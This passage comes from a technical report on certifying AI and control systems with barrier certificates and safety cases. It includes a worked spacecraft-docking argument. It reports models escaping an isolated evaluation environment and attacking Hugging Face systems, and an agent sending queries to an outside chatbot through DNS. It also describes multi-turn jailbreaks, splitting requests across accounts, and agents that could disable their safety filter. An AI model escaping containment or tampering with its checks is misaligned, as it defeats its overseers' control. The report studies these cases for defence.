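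Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But they overlook that a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan to work. They are more convincing when they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world.

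Critics also doubt that outsiders could use these proofs. Someone who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot directly verify that the system answering over the internet is the one the proof covers. To confirm this, an assessor would need access to the developer's software and hardware, and would have to repeat the check whenever either changed.

A critic who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when defending its feasibility and about advanced AI when arguing for its importance. The paper's examples partly support this complaint. The specification for translating computer code is that the new program must be equivalent to the old one and free of certain vulnerabilities, which is precise enough to formalise. The specification for a household robot is that it must ensure "no harm comes to humans", which no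 solver could check as written.

### What a language model lacks

The table compares the ingredients of a barrier certificate for three systems.

| | Drone near a wall | Agent with a spending limit | Chatbot that gives advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Total spent so far | The conversation and the reader's circumstances |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion, with a measured error | Each purchase adds its price | Exact for the text, unknown for the reader |
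| Unsafe set | Distance of zero or less | Total above the limit | Harmful advice, which has no agreed definition |

If the state is only the text so far, the dynamics are known exactly, because each step just adds one token to the text. An engineer could define an unsafe set of texts, such as those that contain a particular password. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that "harm" has disputed borderline cases. A substitute that is easy to measure may track harm well in ordinary use but fail once a system optimises against it.

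Text also lacks the continuity that makes many certificates checkable. A small change in a drone's position changes the value of its barrier function only slightly, so one calculation can cover a box of states. But deleting the word "not" from a medical instruction can reverse its meaning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and there is no obvious way to group them into sets whose members are equally safe.

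### Barrier functions for text and dialogue

Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue nevertheless applied barrier functions to a language model in 2024. Their system, CBF-LLM, filters text generated by Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The state is the text so far, and the control input is the next token. A smaller language model, based on RoBERTa, scores how acceptable the text is, and the filter blocks tokens that would lower the score too quickly. In their experiments, this reduced the number of interventions needed to keep the text acceptable.

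If the score is 0.5 and the filter lets it fall by at most 20% per token, the next score must be at least 0.4 and the one after that at least 0.32, so the score never becomes negative. The filter needs no solver because it computes the score for each candidate token before accepting it. If no candidate passes, the filter can end the text, a simple fallback that a flying drone lacks. However, the guarantee covers only the score. RoBERTa was trained on examples to score text, and nothing proves that text with a positive score is harmless.

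In 2025 Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu used a neural barrier function to defend language models against attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. They represented the dialogue as a state that changes with every query, and trained the barrier function to block queries that would push the dialogue towards a harmful answer. It resisted these attacks better than the safety training, prompting methods and lightweight filters they compared it with. This is experimental evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't prove forward invariance for every conversation, because the method learns both the barrier function and the dialogue's dynamics from examples.

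A dialogue state also omits anything that happens outside the conversation. An attacker could split a request between two accounts so that each conversation stays within its safe set but the combined answers are dangerous.

### What AI laboratories use as evidence

AI laboratories have started using the language of safety cases, but their evidence is mostly empirical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new capabilities bring complexity that nobody designed. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

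OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's current safeguards. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI combines four layers of protection, none of which is formal proof: training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A model must pass a safety review before staff use it outside isolation, and another before public release.

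The evidence for these reviews includes tests of whether a model circumvents restrictions, replays of past programming work, and attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out of the isolated environment. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests by outside organisations.

Two failures show how hard it would be to replace this evidence with a proof. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation by reaching the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through the system that translates internet names into addresses. In both cases, a proof that the environment blocked ordinary web connections could have been correct but useless if the world model behind it left out the service involved.

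Some of OpenAI's safeguards are simple enough that a formal guarantee is plausible. A central control system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher has written. An agent that takes two actions per second could take up to 70 more before it stops. Engineers could try to verify that limit much as they would a drone's stopping distance. However, deciding to give the order can take far longer. In the September incident, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job.

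Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has a similar structure. It proposes training and oversight to align a model, backed by monitoring and access control in case the model is misaligned anyway, and outlines how a safety case could combine these measures.

Research on AI safety cases also relies more on tests than on proofs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies published up to August 2025, a few of which are not specifically about AI. It lists about 40 that explicitly use empirical evidence, such as tests and attempts to provoke failures, and about 14 that use formal methods. The review does not cover AI companies' private safety cases.

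Lee and colleagues found that many safety cases do not define what level of risk is acceptable or how good the evidence must be, and that at most 10% of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after deployment. A certificate would help with the first problem because it requires an exact condition for success. They also note that a supplier may update a language model without the knowledge of the company using it. A certificate would not solve this problem, since a proof about the old model's weights would not carry over to the new one.

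### Certifying what an agent controls

Certificates are more promising for the components through which an agent acts. Omohundro proposes a "gatekeeper" between a complex AI and the world. The AI must supply a proposed action and a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. The safety filters described earlier work similarly, but they either prove a condition for every permitted command in advance or check each command themselves.

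Suppose a language model chooses destinations for the drone in the earlier example and picks one on the far side of a wall. The braking filter stops the drone in time, as it would with any other controller. The filter's proof does not depend on the model, so it holds even if the model is trying to cause a crash, and it still holds after the supplier updates the model.

This independence requires that the language model can influence the drone only through commands that the filter checks. An agent that can also run code might edit the map that records the wall's position, raise the braking strength assumed in the filter, or switch the filter off. An ordinary neural controller cannot do these things because it only outputs numbers. For an agent, the safety case would therefore need evidence that the agent cannot tamper with the filter, its settings or its sensor data. OpenAI's two incidents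 suggest that assessors should not simply assume this.

The filter also leaves most of the agent's task unchecked. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that dependable control cannot determine whether a high-level objective is appropriate or authorised. A hospital robot could avoid every person and wall while delivering the wrong medicine. The certificate would support a claim about collisions, so the hospital would need other safeguards against wrong deliveries, such as a bedside barcode check.

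For purely digital actions, a learned certificate is often unnecessary. If an agent may spend at most £100, a payment service can refuse any purchase that exceeds the remaining balance. The barrier function is 100 minus the amount spent. The engineering problem is making the check reliable. If two purchases of £60 arrive together and the service checks both before recording either, it will approve £120. Conventional program verification can rule out that error without a neural network. Learned certificates are more useful when an agent commands a physical machine whose safe set is too complicated to specify by hand.

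## What a safety argument built on a certificate would need

Take a neural network that controls the last few metres of a spacecraft docking, the problem for which Mandal and colleagues verified their certificates. A 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another in a plane, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton along each axis. Once a second, the network reads the position and velocity and sets the thrust. The safety case makes this top claim:

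*An approach that starts at rest within 2 metres of the target along each axis damages neither spacecraft before the docking latch takes over.*

The latch takes over when the spacecraft enters the docking square, which extends 0.35 metres from the centre along each axis. The claim ends there because the certificate conditions do not restrict the controller's actions inside the square.

Mandal and colleagues' certificates tolerate almost no model error. The engineers could instead use a robust certificate like those of Wang, Wu and Singh, which remains valid as long as no state variable differs from its predicted value by more than 0.0172 after one step.

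### The seven subclaims

| Subclaim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The unsafe set contains every state that could cause damage | Hazard analysis and the rated contact speed of the docking latch | A damaging state outside the set | Safety engineers for both spacecraft |
| 2. The certificate conditions imply safety in the model **(certificate)** | A proof of the general theorem | A premise that this certificate does not meet | A mathematician outside the design team |
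| 3. The conditions hold on the whole stated region **(certificate)** | The verifier's result for every condition | A counterexample, or a query that timed out | A second team that reruns the check |
| 4. The verifier's answer is right | A recorded proof that a separate checker accepts | A false proof from the same version of the tool | A specialist in formal verification |
| 5. The deployed network is the verified one | Matching files, a bound on rounding error and comparisons of outputs | A different weight, unit or scaling factor | The software quality team |
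| 6. The real dynamics stay within the model-error bound | Thruster and sensor tests, then flight trials | A one-step error above 0.0172 | Test engineers who did not build the model |
| 7. The spacecraft starts and stays in the verified region or falls back safely | Tests of the runtime monitor and a separate argument for the fallback | An unchecked start, or an alarm that comes too late | Flight operators |

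The certificate supports only subclaims 2 and 3, which engineers can establish without examining a spacecraft. The other five concern the hazards, tools, flight software, hardware and mission operations.

The argument also has to cover the time between control steps, when the certificate conditions do not apply. The thrust is constant during each second, so the velocity changes almost in a straight line, and the speed can barely exceed the higher of its values at the start and end of that second. In this model, a spacecraft that obeys the speed limit at both times exceeds it in between by less than 0.0003 metres per second. The engineers can account for this by lowering the limit in the proof by that amount.

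### Evidence from outside the certificate

For this starting region, Mandal and colleagues treat a state as unsafe if it is more than 3 metres from the target along either axis or if its speed is above a limit of 0.2 to 0.21 metres per second. Their linear approximation of that limit overestimates the speed and underestimates the distance, so it can class a safe state as unsafe, but not the reverse.

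A hazard analysis would still find damage that this set cannot describe. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from a hazard, uses a fault tree to trace the events that could cause it, and attaches measurable limits to those events. In its example, a self-parking car might fail to detect a pedestrian, and the limits concern conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. For the docking spacecraft, one hazard is an antenna striking the target, which would lead to a limit on rotation. The four-variable model does not include rotation, so the engineers must either extend it or show that another system keeps the spacecraft pointing the right way.

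Subclaim 4 would be weak in a case built on the published docking results, because Marabou records no proof when Gurobi solves the whole problem. Checking a recorded proof can also go wrong. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) used language models to design linear docking controllers with quadratic certificates, and used Lean to check proofs about the best ones. Their first audit looked for unapproved axioms in the text that Lean printed while building each proof. But a proof file can print such text itself, and the audit accepted a proof of a false statement. The new audit gets the list of axioms directly from Lean. The team also tests that the audit rejects a proof that relies on a fake axiom. An assessor could ask for a similar test of any proof checker.

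Comparing the weights is not enough to establish subclaim 5. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) divides a proof about a program that contains a neural network into three parts, which cover the network, the network together with the conversion of its inputs and outputs, and the whole program. The conversion is easy to overlook, but if the verified network expects inputs scaled between −1 and 1, the flight software must scale them in exactly the same way.

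Subclaim 6 needs an error budget. At full thrust, the spacecraft's velocity changes by 0.083 metres per second each step. The budget below uses illustrative figures and assumes that the network's thrust changes by at most 10 newtons for each metre per second of error in the velocity reading.

| Source of error | Largest effect on velocity after one step (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Thrusters 5% stronger or weaker than specified | 0.0042 |
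| Spacecraft 3% lighter after burning fuel | 0.0026 |
| Thrusters misaligned by 2 degrees | 0.0029 |
| Velocity reading wrong by 0.003 m/s | 0.0025 |
| Total | 0.0122 |

The total is below 0.0172, so the certificate covers all four errors together. Sensor requirements can be much stricter. Jain and colleagues' controllers had to bring the spacecraft within 2 centimetres of the target, and the proofs held only for position errors of at most 0.5 to 1 millimetre, depending on the controller.

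Flight trials can then test the budget. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) outlines a programme for a hypothetical neural docking controller. Two real spacecraft perform the approach in phases, and in each phase the controller computes its next action and waits for the operators' permission. After docking, the operators separate the spacecraft and repeat the approach from other angles and in different light. Engineers could record the one-step error throughout.

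For subclaim 7, the monitor can check that the certificate's value is at most 1, with an allowance for sensor error, before it permits an approach. Mandal and colleagues' starting set contains only spacecraft at rest, but their theorem covers any state outside the docking square where the value is at most 1, whether or not the spacecraft is moving.

The safety case would need a separate argument that the fallback, braking to a stop, is safe. Braking from 0.2 metres per second takes 2.4 seconds and 0.24 metres, so at that speed an alarm raised less than 0.24 metres from the target comes too late. The spacecraft also drifts after it stops. If it stops 2 metres directly above the target, orbital motion carries it to about 3.1 metres above within ten minutes, outside the verified region.

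### Removing one subclaim at a time

One way to test the argument is to drop each subclaim in turn and look for an accident that the other six allow.

- **Without 1,** the spacecraft arrives at a permitted speed but has rotated, and its antenna strikes the target.
- **Without 2,** the engineers borrow a continuous-time condition and check only that the certificate's value falls wherever it equals 1. In a system that moves in steps, the value can jump from 0.99 to 1.3 without ever equalling 1.
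- **Without 3,** the conditions hold only within 2 metres of the target. The controller follows a spiral, as Mandal and colleagues' controllers often did, and swings out to 2.5 metres, where the certificate's value rises.
- **Without 5,** the flight software supplies the speed in centimetres per second. The network receives 10 instead of 0.1 and computes the thrust for a state that the spacecraft is not in.
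- **Without 6,** a thruster valve sticks open. The spacecraft gains 0.083 metres per second every second and can break the speed limit within three seconds.
- **Without 7,** an earlier manoeuvre delivers the spacecraft 1 metre from the target at 0.5 metres per second. It needs 1.5 metres to stop.

Without subclaim 4, nobody has a good reason to believe subclaim 3, although a faulty verifier causes no accident if the conditions do hold everywhere.

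### Notations and methods for the argument

Safety engineers often draw an argument like this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, list its six elements. Goals are claims, strategies explain how a goal divides into smaller goals, and solutions are items of evidence. The other three elements are context, assumptions and justifications.

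In the docking case, the top claim and the subclaims are goals, the definition of damage is context, and the verifier's result is a solution. GSN also has assurance claim points, which Loba and colleagues describe as links from a step in the risk argument to a separate confidence argument. Subclaim 4 fits in a confidence argument linked to the step from the verifier's result to subclaim 3.

A GSN diagram can look complete even when an important claim has no evidence. In an example that Yan and colleagues reproduce, "All hazards have been identified" is an assumption. An engineer could treat subclaims 1 and 6 as assumptions too and never test them.

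AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, provides GSN patterns for a machine-learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. The verifier's result would be evidence in the verification stage, and subclaim 5 would belong to deployment. But AMLAS addresses supervised learning, so its requirements for training data are less suited to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It also starts from system-level safety requirements, so the work supporting subclaim 1 has to be done first.

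In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules, under which subclaims should, wherever possible, guarantee the claim above them, not merely make it likely. If a step works only under an extra condition, that condition becomes a side claim with its own evidence. The limit on speed between control steps and the completeness of the list of hazards would both be side claims.

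Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure that they discuss compares the probability p of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with the probability q of seeing it if the claim is false:

(p − q) / (p + q)

In an earlier example, 100,000 random samples had a 61% chance of missing a small faulty patch. A clean result from those samples has p = 1 and q = 0.61, so it scores 0.24. If a verifier proves 90% of valid certificates and 1% of invalid ones, a proof from it scores 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to exact numbers, but the comparison shows why a proof is stronger evidence for subclaim 3 than a clean sample.

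### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, all of which could arise in the docking case:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a counterexample to the certificate conditions.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a bug in the verifier.
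- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, such as a proof that covers each control step but not the time between steps.

Under Assurance 2.0, engineers must search for defeaters and respond to each one by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument to remove it, or accepting it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the top claim justified only when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case fails if it leaves a significant doubt that nobody can eliminate or mitigate.

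Engineers also need to record how they responded to each defeater, because one they dismissed may matter again after a change. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for such records. Its template covers who found the defeater, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the engineers responded.

A card for the stuck valve might list subclaim 6 and the thruster's version, and record that the resulting error of 0.083 metres per second is almost five times the tolerance. The response could be a second valve that cuts off the fuel. The residual risk is that both valves stick, and a change of valve supplier would trigger a new review.

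### Generating evidence automatically

Yan and colleagues automate part of this work for robot software. An engineer writes each requirement in restricted English using a template, and a program translates it into a formal statement. Two model checkers and a theorem prover check the statements, and another program inserts the results into the safety case. The team applied the method to systems including a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle and a robot that removes screws. If the software model changes, the evidence can update automatically, but a person has to rewrite any requirement that changes.

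The method verifies models of conventional control software. To use it for the docking controller, someone would need to add templates for certificate conditions and a connection to a neural network verifier. The extended method could then keep the evidence for subclaim 3 up to date, but no verifier can supply the hazard analysis or the thruster tests.

### What a certificate file should contain

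A stranger should be able to repeat the check without asking the design team anything. For the docking certificate, the file would need

- the weights of the controller and certificate, stored without rounding, along with the activation functions, input scaling and thrust limits,
- any code wrapped around the networks, such as the rule in Mandal and colleagues' certificates that returns −10 in the docking square and 1.2 in the unsafe set,
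- the dynamics with every coefficient, including the mass, the orbital rate, the time step and the rounded sines and cosines that the verifier used,
- the starting, docking and unsafe sets, the region searched and any linear approximations,
- the required decrease per step, the model-error bound and the solver's numerical tolerances,
- the versions and settings of the verifier and every solver or library it calls, with the exact queries,
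- the proof and the version of the proof checker, and
- a digital fingerprint of the deployed software, with sample inputs and expected outputs.

A safety argument needs the trained weights themselves, because running the training code again may produce a different network. It also needs exact arithmetic for any figures derived from the certificate. Jain and colleagues found that ordinary rounded logarithms could give a bound of 10,000 steps on docking time when the correct bound was 10,001.

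Their software rebuilds and audits every generated certificate automatically. It also regenerates five of them from stored parameters and compares the files and lists of theorems with a fixed record. The comparison guards against a file that still passes the proof check but proves something different.

### When something changes

The main certificate condition compares the certificate's current value with its value after the controller acts and the spacecraft moves. Retraining the controller or changing the spacecraft alters that second value, so the old proof no longer applies. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, a proof about the old controller scores zero as evidence about the new one, because it would exist whether or not the new one was safe.

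The remedy is to fix the new weights and verify again, as *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) does after retraining.

A robust certificate can still hold after a small change to the network. Suppose a verifier proves that the retrained network's thrust differs from the old network's by at most 0.05 newtons along either axis. The change adds at most 0.0042 metres per second to the error budget, for a total of 0.0164, still within the tolerance.

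The robust certificate could also cover a move to another orbit. Mandal and colleagues use an orbital rate of 0.001027 radians per second, and Jain and colleagues use 0.00113. Within the verified region, switching from one to the other changes the velocity after one step by only about 0.00004 metres per second, which the robust certificate would easily cover. A certificate that has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step might not cover the change, so someone would have to verify it again.

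According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, evidence for one configuration cannot be assumed to remain valid after a material change. But a change need not affect the whole argument.

| Change | Subclaims to establish again |
|---|---|
| Retrained controller | 3, 4 and 5, and the sensor part of 6 |
| New certificate for the same controller | 3, 4 and 7, and 2 if it is of a new kind |
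| New flight computer | 5, and 6 if delays change |
| Heavier payload or different thrusters | 6 and 7, and 3 and 4 if the error exceeds the tolerance |
| New target spacecraft | 1, and any others that depend on the unsafe set |
| Bug found in the verifier | 4, and 3 if the bug could have affected the result |

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to manage such updates. When a runtime monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the corresponding goal in the GSN diagram would reopen. After any change, engineers would classify each affected goal as valid, invalid or uncertain, and plan the new work using cost estimates recorded during design. Their software already regenerates parts of an argument when one model checker's results change, but the monitoring and change-management stages are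 still proposals.

### The cost of verifying again

Computing time depends mainly on the type of controller. Jain and colleagues' exact checks of linear docking controllers take milliseconds. For Mandal and colleagues' neural controllers with a 2-metre starting region, runs of training and verification took between 70 minutes and 2.3 hours. The successful check that ended each run took only part of that time. Only two of five runs succeeded for a 3-metre region, so a team that retrains a controller cannot count on getting a new certificate.

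A new check can also confirm a certificate but show that it guarantees less. Jain and colleagues checked 24 controllers with a simplified model that ignores how thrust changes the position within a step, then again with a model that includes this effect. All 24 kept a certificate, and their guaranteed docking times changed only modestly, to between 0.78 and 1.08 times their previous values. On a related spacecraft pursuit task, however, the guaranteed capture distance of the six best designs grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7. An assessor therefore has to compare the new figures with the safety requirement, even when the verifier again reports success.

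Physical tests can take far longer than running the verifier, which takes only a few hours. If new thrusters invalidate the error budget, the engineers must measure those thrusters and may have to repeat flight trials such as the 300 one-hour missions described earlier.
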